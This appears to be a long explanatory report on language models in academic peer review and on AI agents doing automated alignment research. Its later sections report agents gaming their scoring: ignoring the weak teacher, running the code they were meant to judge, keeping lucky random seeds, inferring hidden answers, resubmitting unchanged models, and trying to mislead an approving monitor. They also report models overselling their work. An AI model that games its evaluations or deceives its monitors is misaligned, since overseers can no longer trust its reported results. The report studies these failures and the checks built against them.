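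Reviewers and chairs also answered questions about the AI reviews alone. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and about 49% agreed that it had missed problems a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

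Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and checking whether the resulting reviews mentioned them. The full system caught 63.9%, while a single request for a review caught 42.9%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors about the significance of the work (44.8%). A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot is making something close to the single request, so the full system's results don't apply to ordinary use.

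Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that researchers should generally judge AI reviewers by the errors they find rather than by how closely their reviews resemble human ones. They built a similar test by planting 1,164 contradictions in conference papers. Unlike ratings, such tests have a clear right answer. But counting only the planted errors a system finds doesn't penalise false alarms, so an AI that objected to every line of a paper would score very well.

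### Checking the criticisms one by one

The most informative comparison comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the ICML trial. They recruited 45 scientists, each working in their own field, to judge 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones. For those with at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

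They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table shows the average share of criticisms that were correct, and the share that passed all three tests with the highest rating for significance.

| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
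| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer, and all three models scored clearly higher than the worst.

Two features of the design help the models. The researchers told them to support every claim with quotations, which human reviewers don't usually do. They also limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the models, but it also encourages them to leave out minor points, which raises the share of important ones. In total, though, the scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 to those from GPT-5.2, so an author would have learned about twice as much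 from the best human.

About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper, and 81.8% of these were correct. But all three models together raised only 59.2% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. Their mistakes often came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield or from losing track of material spread over many files. They also tended to treat small issues as serious ones.

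### Attention to the appendix

Newer models read more of the paper than most people do. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked recent GPT and Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to review 800 conference papers with long appendices. On the ICLR 2027 papers among them, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with under 30% for the older GPT-5 and 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

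Ghosh and colleagues consider this a bias, because authors put their main ideas in the body of the paper and use the appendix for supporting detail. Human reviewers direct much of their criticism at the first five pages, where authors explain what they are trying to do and why it matters. The models rarely question those pages and instead ask for more random seeds, significance tests and confidence intervals.

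The 62% overstates how far the models stray from the main text. Only about 14% of the weaknesses they listed came from the appendix alone. The others that used the appendix combined it with the body of the paper, for example by noticing that an equation multiplies a term by a different factor than the appendix reports. A careful reviewer would want to know about such a mismatch, but ICML doesn't require reviewers to read appendices. Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether the models' criticisms were correct, so some of what they call bias may be thoroughness.

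The focus on appendices seems to be reaching the reviews that people submit. In a sample of official ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix stayed between about 6% and 11% through the 2026 conference, then jumped to 27.6% for 2027. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove models caused this, but few other explanations would fit such a sudden change. Authors may now spend more of their reply answering questions about minor experiments and less defending the idea.

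### Should models do more of the reviewing?

Supporters of AI reviewing can build a good case from these studies. Many papers go to a tired reviewer with four other papers to judge rather than to the best human reviewer, and in the study by the 45 scientists every model beat the weakest human reviewer on the combined measure. People are also poor at finding errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had planted. A model can check every equation against every table for less than a dollar, and the reviewer can discard any comments that turn out to be wrong. When ICLR tested such help in a randomised trial, some reviews improved and nothing measurable got worse.

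The argument is strongest for tasks where a person can quickly verify the model's answer, such as finding a mismatch between an equation and a table. It is weaker for judging whether an idea is new or important. The AAAI respondents complained about these judgments, and a reviewer who doesn't know the field can't easily tell when the model is wrong.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews. They say an AI reviewer must, at a minimum, preserve the variety of expert opinion and be hard to manipulate, and they find that current systems fail both conditions. For instance, authors can write their papers to please AI reviewers without improving the science.

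They also compared how well scores from human and AI-written reviews matched the final decisions at ICLR 2026. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because area chairs read the human reviews when they made those decisions and may have given less weight to reviews they suspected a model had written. The papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy.

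AI reviewers' scores vary a great deal from model to model. In a test by Baumann and colleagues on 60 ICLR papers, a GPT-based reviewer gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and a Claude-based one 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested newer models on 300 papers from the same conference and found that only Gemini gave consistently higher scores than people did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers much as people did, but gave lower scores to the best papers, which the conference had chosen for talks. All three models' scores separated accepted from rejected papers, but unlike the human scores, none separated the best papers from the ordinary accepted ones. If reviewers let a model suggest the score, a paper's chances could depend on which model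 they use.

Human reviewing is bad too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues accept this, but argue that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a widely used model repeats its mistakes on thousands of papers. They also argue that the prospect of better models is no reason to deploy a system that fails now. They want any AI reviewer to pass tests for manipulation and false alarms before it is used, and they want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use.

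The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Baumann and colleagues object to handing over the judgment of a paper to models, but not to using them to look for formatting errors or invented references. They also praise the ICLR feedback trial as an example of how to test a tool before relying on it. Supporters who want AI reviews only as an extra opinion, as at AAAI, mostly agree that people should decide.

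In an experiment now under way, EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews are. The AI reviews play no part in the decision. Authors know their papers better than anyone, but they also have an interest in finding criticism inaccurate. Independent experts would be better judges, but they need a lot of time. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 82 papers, or more than four hours each time one of them assessed a paper's reviews.

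## Whether several reviews of one paper are still independent

A venue asks for three reviews of a paper because different readers notice different faults. One reviewer may know the statistics, another the older literature, and a third may have tried the same method and seen it fail. In a 1990 study by Fiske and Fogg, which Gusev cites, two reviewers of the same paper usually had no criticism in common. More recently, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review, although 43.8% concerned a part of the paper that the other reviewer also criticised.

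If a paper's three reviewers all consult the same language model, their reviews may amount to fewer than three independent readings.

### Two reasons for agreeing

Reviewers sometimes agree because a fault is real. If a paper leaves out the strongest competing method, most people who know the field will notice, and two separate complaints about the omission are better evidence than one.

Two reviewers may also agree because they took the criticism from the same source. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air quality for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The paper did correct it and gave the equation in its methods section. If two reviewers had copied this criticism from Claude, the area chair would have seen two experts agree on a fault the paper didn't have.

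An area chair who sees only the reviews can't easily tell whether reviewers agree because the paper has a real fault or because they used the same model. Both can be true, since a model may point several reviewers to a real fault.

### Counting shared criticisms

Gusev measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, first listed the criticisms in each review. Each criticism had to be a single problem that the authors could answer with one fix or reply. For each one, the model copied the reviewer's words and added a one-sentence paraphrase.

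In a separate step, the model received only the lists of criticisms from all reviews of one paper and grouped the criticisms that described the same problem. For example, "No comparison with DPO" and "Why is DPO not among the baselines?" count as the same problem because one new experiment would answer both, but complaints about two different missing baselines count as separate problems.

Gusev then calculated the critique overlap of each pair of reviews:

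overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. An overlap of 100% means that the longer review raises every problem in the shorter one, though it may also raise others. Gusev averaged the overlap across the pairs of reviews within each paper, then across papers.

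Gusev checked the first step against two public sets of reviews in which people had already marked the criticisms. The model found 96.7% of the marked criticisms in one set and 94.2% in the other. No such labels exist for the grouping step, so Gusev compared Luna's matches with the majority vote of three other models. About 84% of Luna's matches agreed with the majority, and Luna found about 78% of the majority's matches. All four models could share a mistaken idea of what counts as the same problem, which this comparison would not detect.

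When each model did both steps alone on a set of test reviews, the average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, so the exact level depends on which model does the counting. But with all four models, overlap at ICLR rose clearly between 2026 and 2027, by 7.0 to 9.6 points. There was also almost no overlap between reviews of different papers, so the models weren't simply matching stock phrases.

| ICLR reviews of one paper | 2026 | 2027 |
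|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Different problems in three reviews together | 19.9 | 19.0 |

The overlap between reviews nearly doubled, but the number of distinct problems reported to authors fell by only about 5%. A third review still adds more than five problems that the other two missed.

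From 2020 to 2025, overlap at ICLR stayed between 8.9% and 10.8%. Those figures come from final reviews, while the 2026 and 2027 figures come from reviews at the discussion phase, so the last two years are directly comparable only with each other. Overlap also rose among accepted papers at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, and at NeurIPS, from 8.0% in 2024 to 9.1% in 2025.

### Did language models cause the rise?

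Gusev compared reviews of papers that had at least two reviews flagged by MELD, a text classifier, and at least two unflagged. In the 2026 and 2027 ICLR reviews, two flagged reviews of such a paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones. Both pairs concern the same paper, so an unusually obvious fault in some papers can't explain the gap. With GigaCheck's flags, the gap was 5.4 points.

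One possible explanation for the gap is that two reviews in the same polished style are easier to match. To test this, Gusev had Luna rewrite two old human reviews of each of 600 ICLR papers while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised their overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. Style could therefore account for about a fifth of the gap.

A high MELD score alone doesn't produce the gap. If MELD were just picking out people who tend to raise common criticisms, with or without a model, the gap should also appear in reviews from before ChatGPT. Gusev treated the 45% of reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest MELD scores as flagged and repeated the comparison. These reviews overlapped less than the others in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and about equally in 2023.

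The comparison still doesn't prove that models caused it. A hurried reviewer may both use a model and stick to the obvious problems, which other reviewers also notice. The check on old reviews can't rule this out, because hurried reviewers had no chatbot to turn to before ChatGPT.

Overlap also rose between reviews that MELD didn't flag, from 10.8% in 2026 to 14.5% in 2027. If overlap had risen by that much for every pair, the overall figure would have gone up by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take criticisms from a model and rewrite them in their own words, which no text classifier can detect.

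The spread of flagged reviews explains little of the rise in average overlap. Pairs in which both reviews were flagged grew from 21.3% to 40.4% of all pairs. With a constant gap of 4.5 points, that growth would add only about 0.9 points to the average. Most of the rise happened because reviews became more alike within each group, especially the flagged pairs, whose overlap went from 14.1% to 27.5%. Newer models may be leading reviewers to the same details. Ghosh and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers suddenly began to criticise appendices much more often that same year.

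ICLR also changed its review form for 2027, asking for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which could push reviewers towards the same central problems. However, reviewers listed as many problems as before, and an earlier change that added a field on topics such as clarity and novelty had raised overlap by only about a point. All reviewers saw the new wording, so it doesn't explain why flagged pairs overlap more than unflagged pairs on the same paper.

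### What a shared source can cost

Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Now suppose that half the time they all rely on one source, which also misses the flaw 60% of the time, and that they work independently otherwise. The chance that all three miss it becomes

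0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.216 = 0.408, or 40.8%.

Two fully independent reviewers would both miss the flaw only 36% of the time, so the venue's three reviews would give it less protection than two independent ones.

The 50% in this example is the probability that the reviewers share a source. Critique overlap is a different measure, so an overlap of 21.3% among ICLR reviewers doesn't mean that they share a source 21.3% of the time. Independent reviewers who each catch any given flaw 40% of the time would have an overlap of around 40%. Reviewers who share a source could also have a low overlap, if each picks different items from a model's long list. Overlap also leaves out the problems that no reviewer raised, which are the dangerous ones. A sudden rise in overlap is a reason to suspect more sharing, but the overlap figure can't be used in the formula.

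### When the author uses a model too

Reviewers can also lose independence from the author. If the same model helps write and review a paper, it might favour its own style or accept its own mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to classify papers and reviews as model-assisted, then compared the scores. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, after adjusting for research area, model-assisted reviews gave higher scores than unassisted reviews did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for model-assisted papers on a ten-point scale. The 0.38-point difference between these gaps is the interaction, and it looks like models favouring work written with models.

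The tendency of model-assisted reviews to favor model-assisted papers shrank when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with both model-assisted and unassisted reviews, the assisted reviews gave higher scores, by 0.34 points for model-assisted papers and 0.24 points for other papers. The remaining difference of 0.10 could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers alone, they found no significant difference.

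Their explanation is that model-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not a model helped write the paper. They set aside one human review of each paper to judge its quality separately. When that review gave a score of 3 or less, model-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones did. This difference disappeared for good papers. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited from the leniency more often.

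This makes strong favouritism unlikely, but a small amount could have gone undetected, since the strongest group contained only 29 model-assisted papers. The leniency is a problem with or without favouritism. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR papers, nearly all its scores were 6 or 7, whatever the quality of the paper. Human reviewers who used a model still distinguished good papers from bad ones, though less sharply than those who didn't.

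Authors can also use a model to prepare a paper for the reviewer's model. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using AI-written reviews of them, with no person checking the results. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the science was the same. A subtler problem arises when an author honestly fixes every flaw a chatbot finds. A reviewer who then consults the same chatbot will learn of few flaws, and those that remain will mostly be ones the chatbot can't detect.

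### Panels made up of AI reviewers

Researchers can observe a shared source more directly by having several models review the same papers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (EMNLP 2026). Gusev reports that model-generated reviews were more similar to each other than human reviews were.

AI reviews of the same paper make similar criticisms as well as using similar wording, which would be harmless on its own. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews list fewer criticisms. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each produce 81 pairs, while two AI reviews with four each produce 16, so each match raises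 the AI percentage more. Even so, 21% of 16 pairs is about three matches, which suggests that the two AI reviewers shared most of their four criticisms.

Together, the three AI reviewers criticised 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms. An author with three AI reviewers would hear about most of the experiments and figures that a person would criticise, but often not what the person thought was wrong with them.

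AI reviewers' scores also converge. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

In the largest test, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another person did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

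A standard formula explains why extra reviewers add so little. If n scores are equally noisy and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With eight scores and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.6. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

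Wei and colleagues pooled all the models' reviews, which still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. This is less serious than it sounds, since one human reviewer in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues missed about three quarters of another's criticisms. The measure also doesn't count valid problems that only the models found.

Reading each other's reviews didn't correct the models' shared errors. Their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). In one case, nine models acting as area chairs read only AI reviews and all voted to accept a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews instead, most voted to reject it. Across all submissions, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and 5.8% after reading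 human ones. The conference wasn't always right, but nobody could tell from a unanimous vote alone that the models had diverged from its decision.

### Different models, prompts and roles

Supporters of AI reviewing can reply that a venue could make its three reviewers differ by using models from different companies, varying the prompts, or telling one model to check the proofs and another to look for missing references.

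Reviews written with models from different companies are less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

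Some of this shared failure may occur simply because certain questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, measured how often models failed on the same questions and found that the typical correlation nearly vanished after adjusting for difficulty. A small dependence remained in a second test with ten models. This is a fair objection to studies that look only at models, but a weaker one to the study by Wei and colleagues, because human reviewers had judged the same papers and their errors were much less correlated. Difficulty could still explain part of that gap if different papers are hard for models and for people.

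Making one model's output more random doesn't seem to add much variety. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At 2.0 the output was often gibberish. The experiment tested ideas, not reviews, but it suggests that a model run three times will mostly make the same points.

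Assigned roles look more promising. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several specialised agents search the literature and question the paper before writing a review. On a measure of how much repeated reviews of one paper differ, the system scored 0.31, while other automated systems reached at most 0.25 and human reviewers 0.43. It closed about a third of the gap between the next-best system and human reviewers. Its developers think the variety comes from each run finding different papers and asking different questions, which would mean the reviews differ in evidence and not just in tone.

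A reviewer could add variety by inventing faults, so Wei and colleagues looked at scoring accuracy as well as independence. They tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses, and discouraging the models from conforming. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Future models may converge further if developers train them on today's reviews. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training on AI-written reviews narrowed a model's range of scores and made its reviews of the same paper more alike. The experiment used only one family of models and two rounds of training, and its similarity measure may partly reflect style.

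A better reply is that reviews can catch more flaws even when they are less independent. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct than reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had already judged unusually good. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 60% of the time, all three miss it 21.6% of the time. A model that misses it 20% of the time would do better alone, even if all three reviewers copied from it. The objection by Baumann and colleagues still applies, though, because such a model would repeat its misses across many papers.

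Combining people and models avoids much of this trade-off. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared one AI reviewer with one human reviewer, about 5% of the pairs of criticisms matched, close to the 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce variety only slightly. A venue can arrange this mix openly, but not if reviewers decide privately whether to use a model. At ICLR 2027, MELD flagged both reviews in 40% of pairs and neither review in only 15%.

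## What AI systems now do in alignment research, and how the results are checked

Reviewers who use language models are usually judging research done by people, whereas in automated alignment research, AI agents do much of the research and other models often check it. The reliability of the results depends largely on whether the task had a clear test of success.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues define a crisp task as one where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if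 they can't write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are difficult to supervise when human judgement tends to err systematically.

Alignment research contains both kinds of task. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists crisp tasks such as auditing games, in which an agent looks for a flaw that researchers have planted in a model, and making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Each gives a number that anyone can check. A threat model, or a prediction that a safety technique will keep working on smarter systems, is much harder to score. Somebody also has to decide which numbers are worth improving. Cotton-Barratt writes that in current practice, designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

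Many tasks produce a measurable result that still depends on the agent's judgement. For example, an agent's success rate at provoking bad behaviour from a model depends on the test scenarios that the agent chose to build.

Agents' results on tasks that are easy to check are a poor guide to how well they do tasks that are hard to check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks and those that a program can't easily check. The essay *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do, because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train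 models on.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. In an April 2026 Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model teach a larger one as a stand-in for that situation. The task was to train the larger model well using only the small model's labels, which were often wrong.

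The main dataset consisted of pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which reply people preferred. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger student model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, which is a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

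Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had an isolated workspace, a forum where it could read the others' findings, a shared store of code, and a server that scored its predictions. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

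Most of the agents' methods were fairly simple. One of the stranger ones, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the text. The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they still scored almost three times as high as the two people, but they soon settled on a few similar ideas, much as AI reviewers of one paper tend to make the same criticisms.

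The comparison favored the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked to the scoring server, so they chose their methods partly by their scores on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a practice set. The winning method would probably score below 0.97 on new data, but further tests are needed to find out how far below.

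### What the checks found

The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding problems, allowing changes only to the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

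In a harder test, Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' methods to train a real product, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method, and they suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, not the one that had scored 0.97. The best method may therefore never have been tested on a real product.

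The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or sorted them by which model had written them. Some trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the best result. Others used the scoring server's replies to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

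Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but neither account explains how people found each trick. Some would be obvious to anyone who read the code, since a method that runs the programs doesn't need a teacher. A lucky random start is harder to spot because the winning code looks the same as a legitimate one, so someone would need a record of the failed runs to find it. The experiment produced such records, and the researchers kept the important logs outside the agents' workspaces so the agents couldn't accidentally delete them.

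Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. In mathematics and coding, testing on harder problems of the same type didn't expose the shortcuts, because the shortcuts worked on those problems too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did with their two leading methods.

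### Ten alignment failures

A second experiment, in August 2026, was closer to ordinary safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These behaviours included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user.

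Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score about 25%, and one that closed none of the gap on the third would score zero.

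The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues finally tested these methods with Petri, an auditing tool that uses models both to invent scenarios and to judge the resulting behaviour. The methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison. The gains on the unseen benchmark carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

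For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without failing a check on the model's general abilities.

The researchers had only one attempt, however, and never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 agent runs started from the human ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests the agents didn't need help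 choosing a method, but people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks.

The study had more defences against cheating than the April experiment. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and couldn't change it after seeing the results. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another monitor checked that the paper matched the code. After each run, a monitor searched the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

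This search identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors detected. This cheating was fairly easy to detect because the agents weren't trying hard to hide it, and an agent that never wrote down its intention would have been harder to catch.

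### What a fixed benchmark can certify

The benchmark results in the August study are good evidence that the agents changed the behaviour the benchmarks were measuring. People inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because methods the agents developed against only one did not generalise.

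But the held-out benchmark always tested the same mechanism as the others. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. A model can also lie because someone instructs it to, but Chen and colleagues treat that as a separate problem that their test doesn't cover. For power seeking, the held-out test used new games from a benchmark the agents were already trying to improve on. A good result there is weaker evidence than a good result on an unrelated task.

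The check on general abilities was also rather loose. It tested knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the model had clearly become worse. It used so few questions that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are hard to explain by chance, even though some methods started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

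They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A benchmark can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of, or one that appears only after days of independent work.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%, with only about 2,400 examples. This task is more realistic than improving a small open model. But the 65% comes from the Petri audit, which the agent was optimising for, so it is weaker evidence than the main study's Petri results, which were not used to choose the methods.

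### How findings reach readers

Alignment researchers publish in several ways, most of which don't require outside review. Conferences send papers to reviewers before accepting them, with the difficulties that ICML and ICLR have had. Researchers can post a paper as a preprint as soon as they consider it finished, without waiting for a journal or conference. Laboratories decide what to put on their own blogs. On forums such as LessWrong, readers can usually comment on a post only after it is public.

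The same finding may appear in more than one of these places. Chen and colleagues' study appeared as a paper, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog and an announcement on the company's main site, and the claims get stronger from one to the next. According to a caption in the paper, the agents improved safety "while largely preserving capability". Chen and colleagues dropped "largely" from that caption in the blog post. The summary of Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes fixes "without degrading capabilities". Only the paper's appendix reports that instruction-following fell for all ten methods.

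Researchers can also build on findings before any conference has reviewed them. Chen and colleagues cite the April experiment as a blog post and many of their other references as preprints. Some of those preprints may since have passed peer review, but a reader can't tell from the citation. Nobody seems to have counted how much alignment research ever goes through peer review.

A developer usually describes its own safety tests in a system card, a document it publishes with a new model. No conference reviews these cards, although outside organisations contribute to some. METR wrote a summary of its findings for the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had the chance to edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the main results depend on internal methods or on settings unavailable to the public.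 Outsiders therefore can't fully repeat those tests. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that, in the cards it examined, Anthropic gave more detail on model comparisons than OpenAI and Google did.

Other reviews come from volunteers after the model is in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how often Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. Anthropic had reported that this suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that the card barely estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which readers need to know before relying on the audit. A good conference reviewer would ask the same sort of question, but Anthropic didn't have to answer it before releasing the model.

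### Models that help to test models

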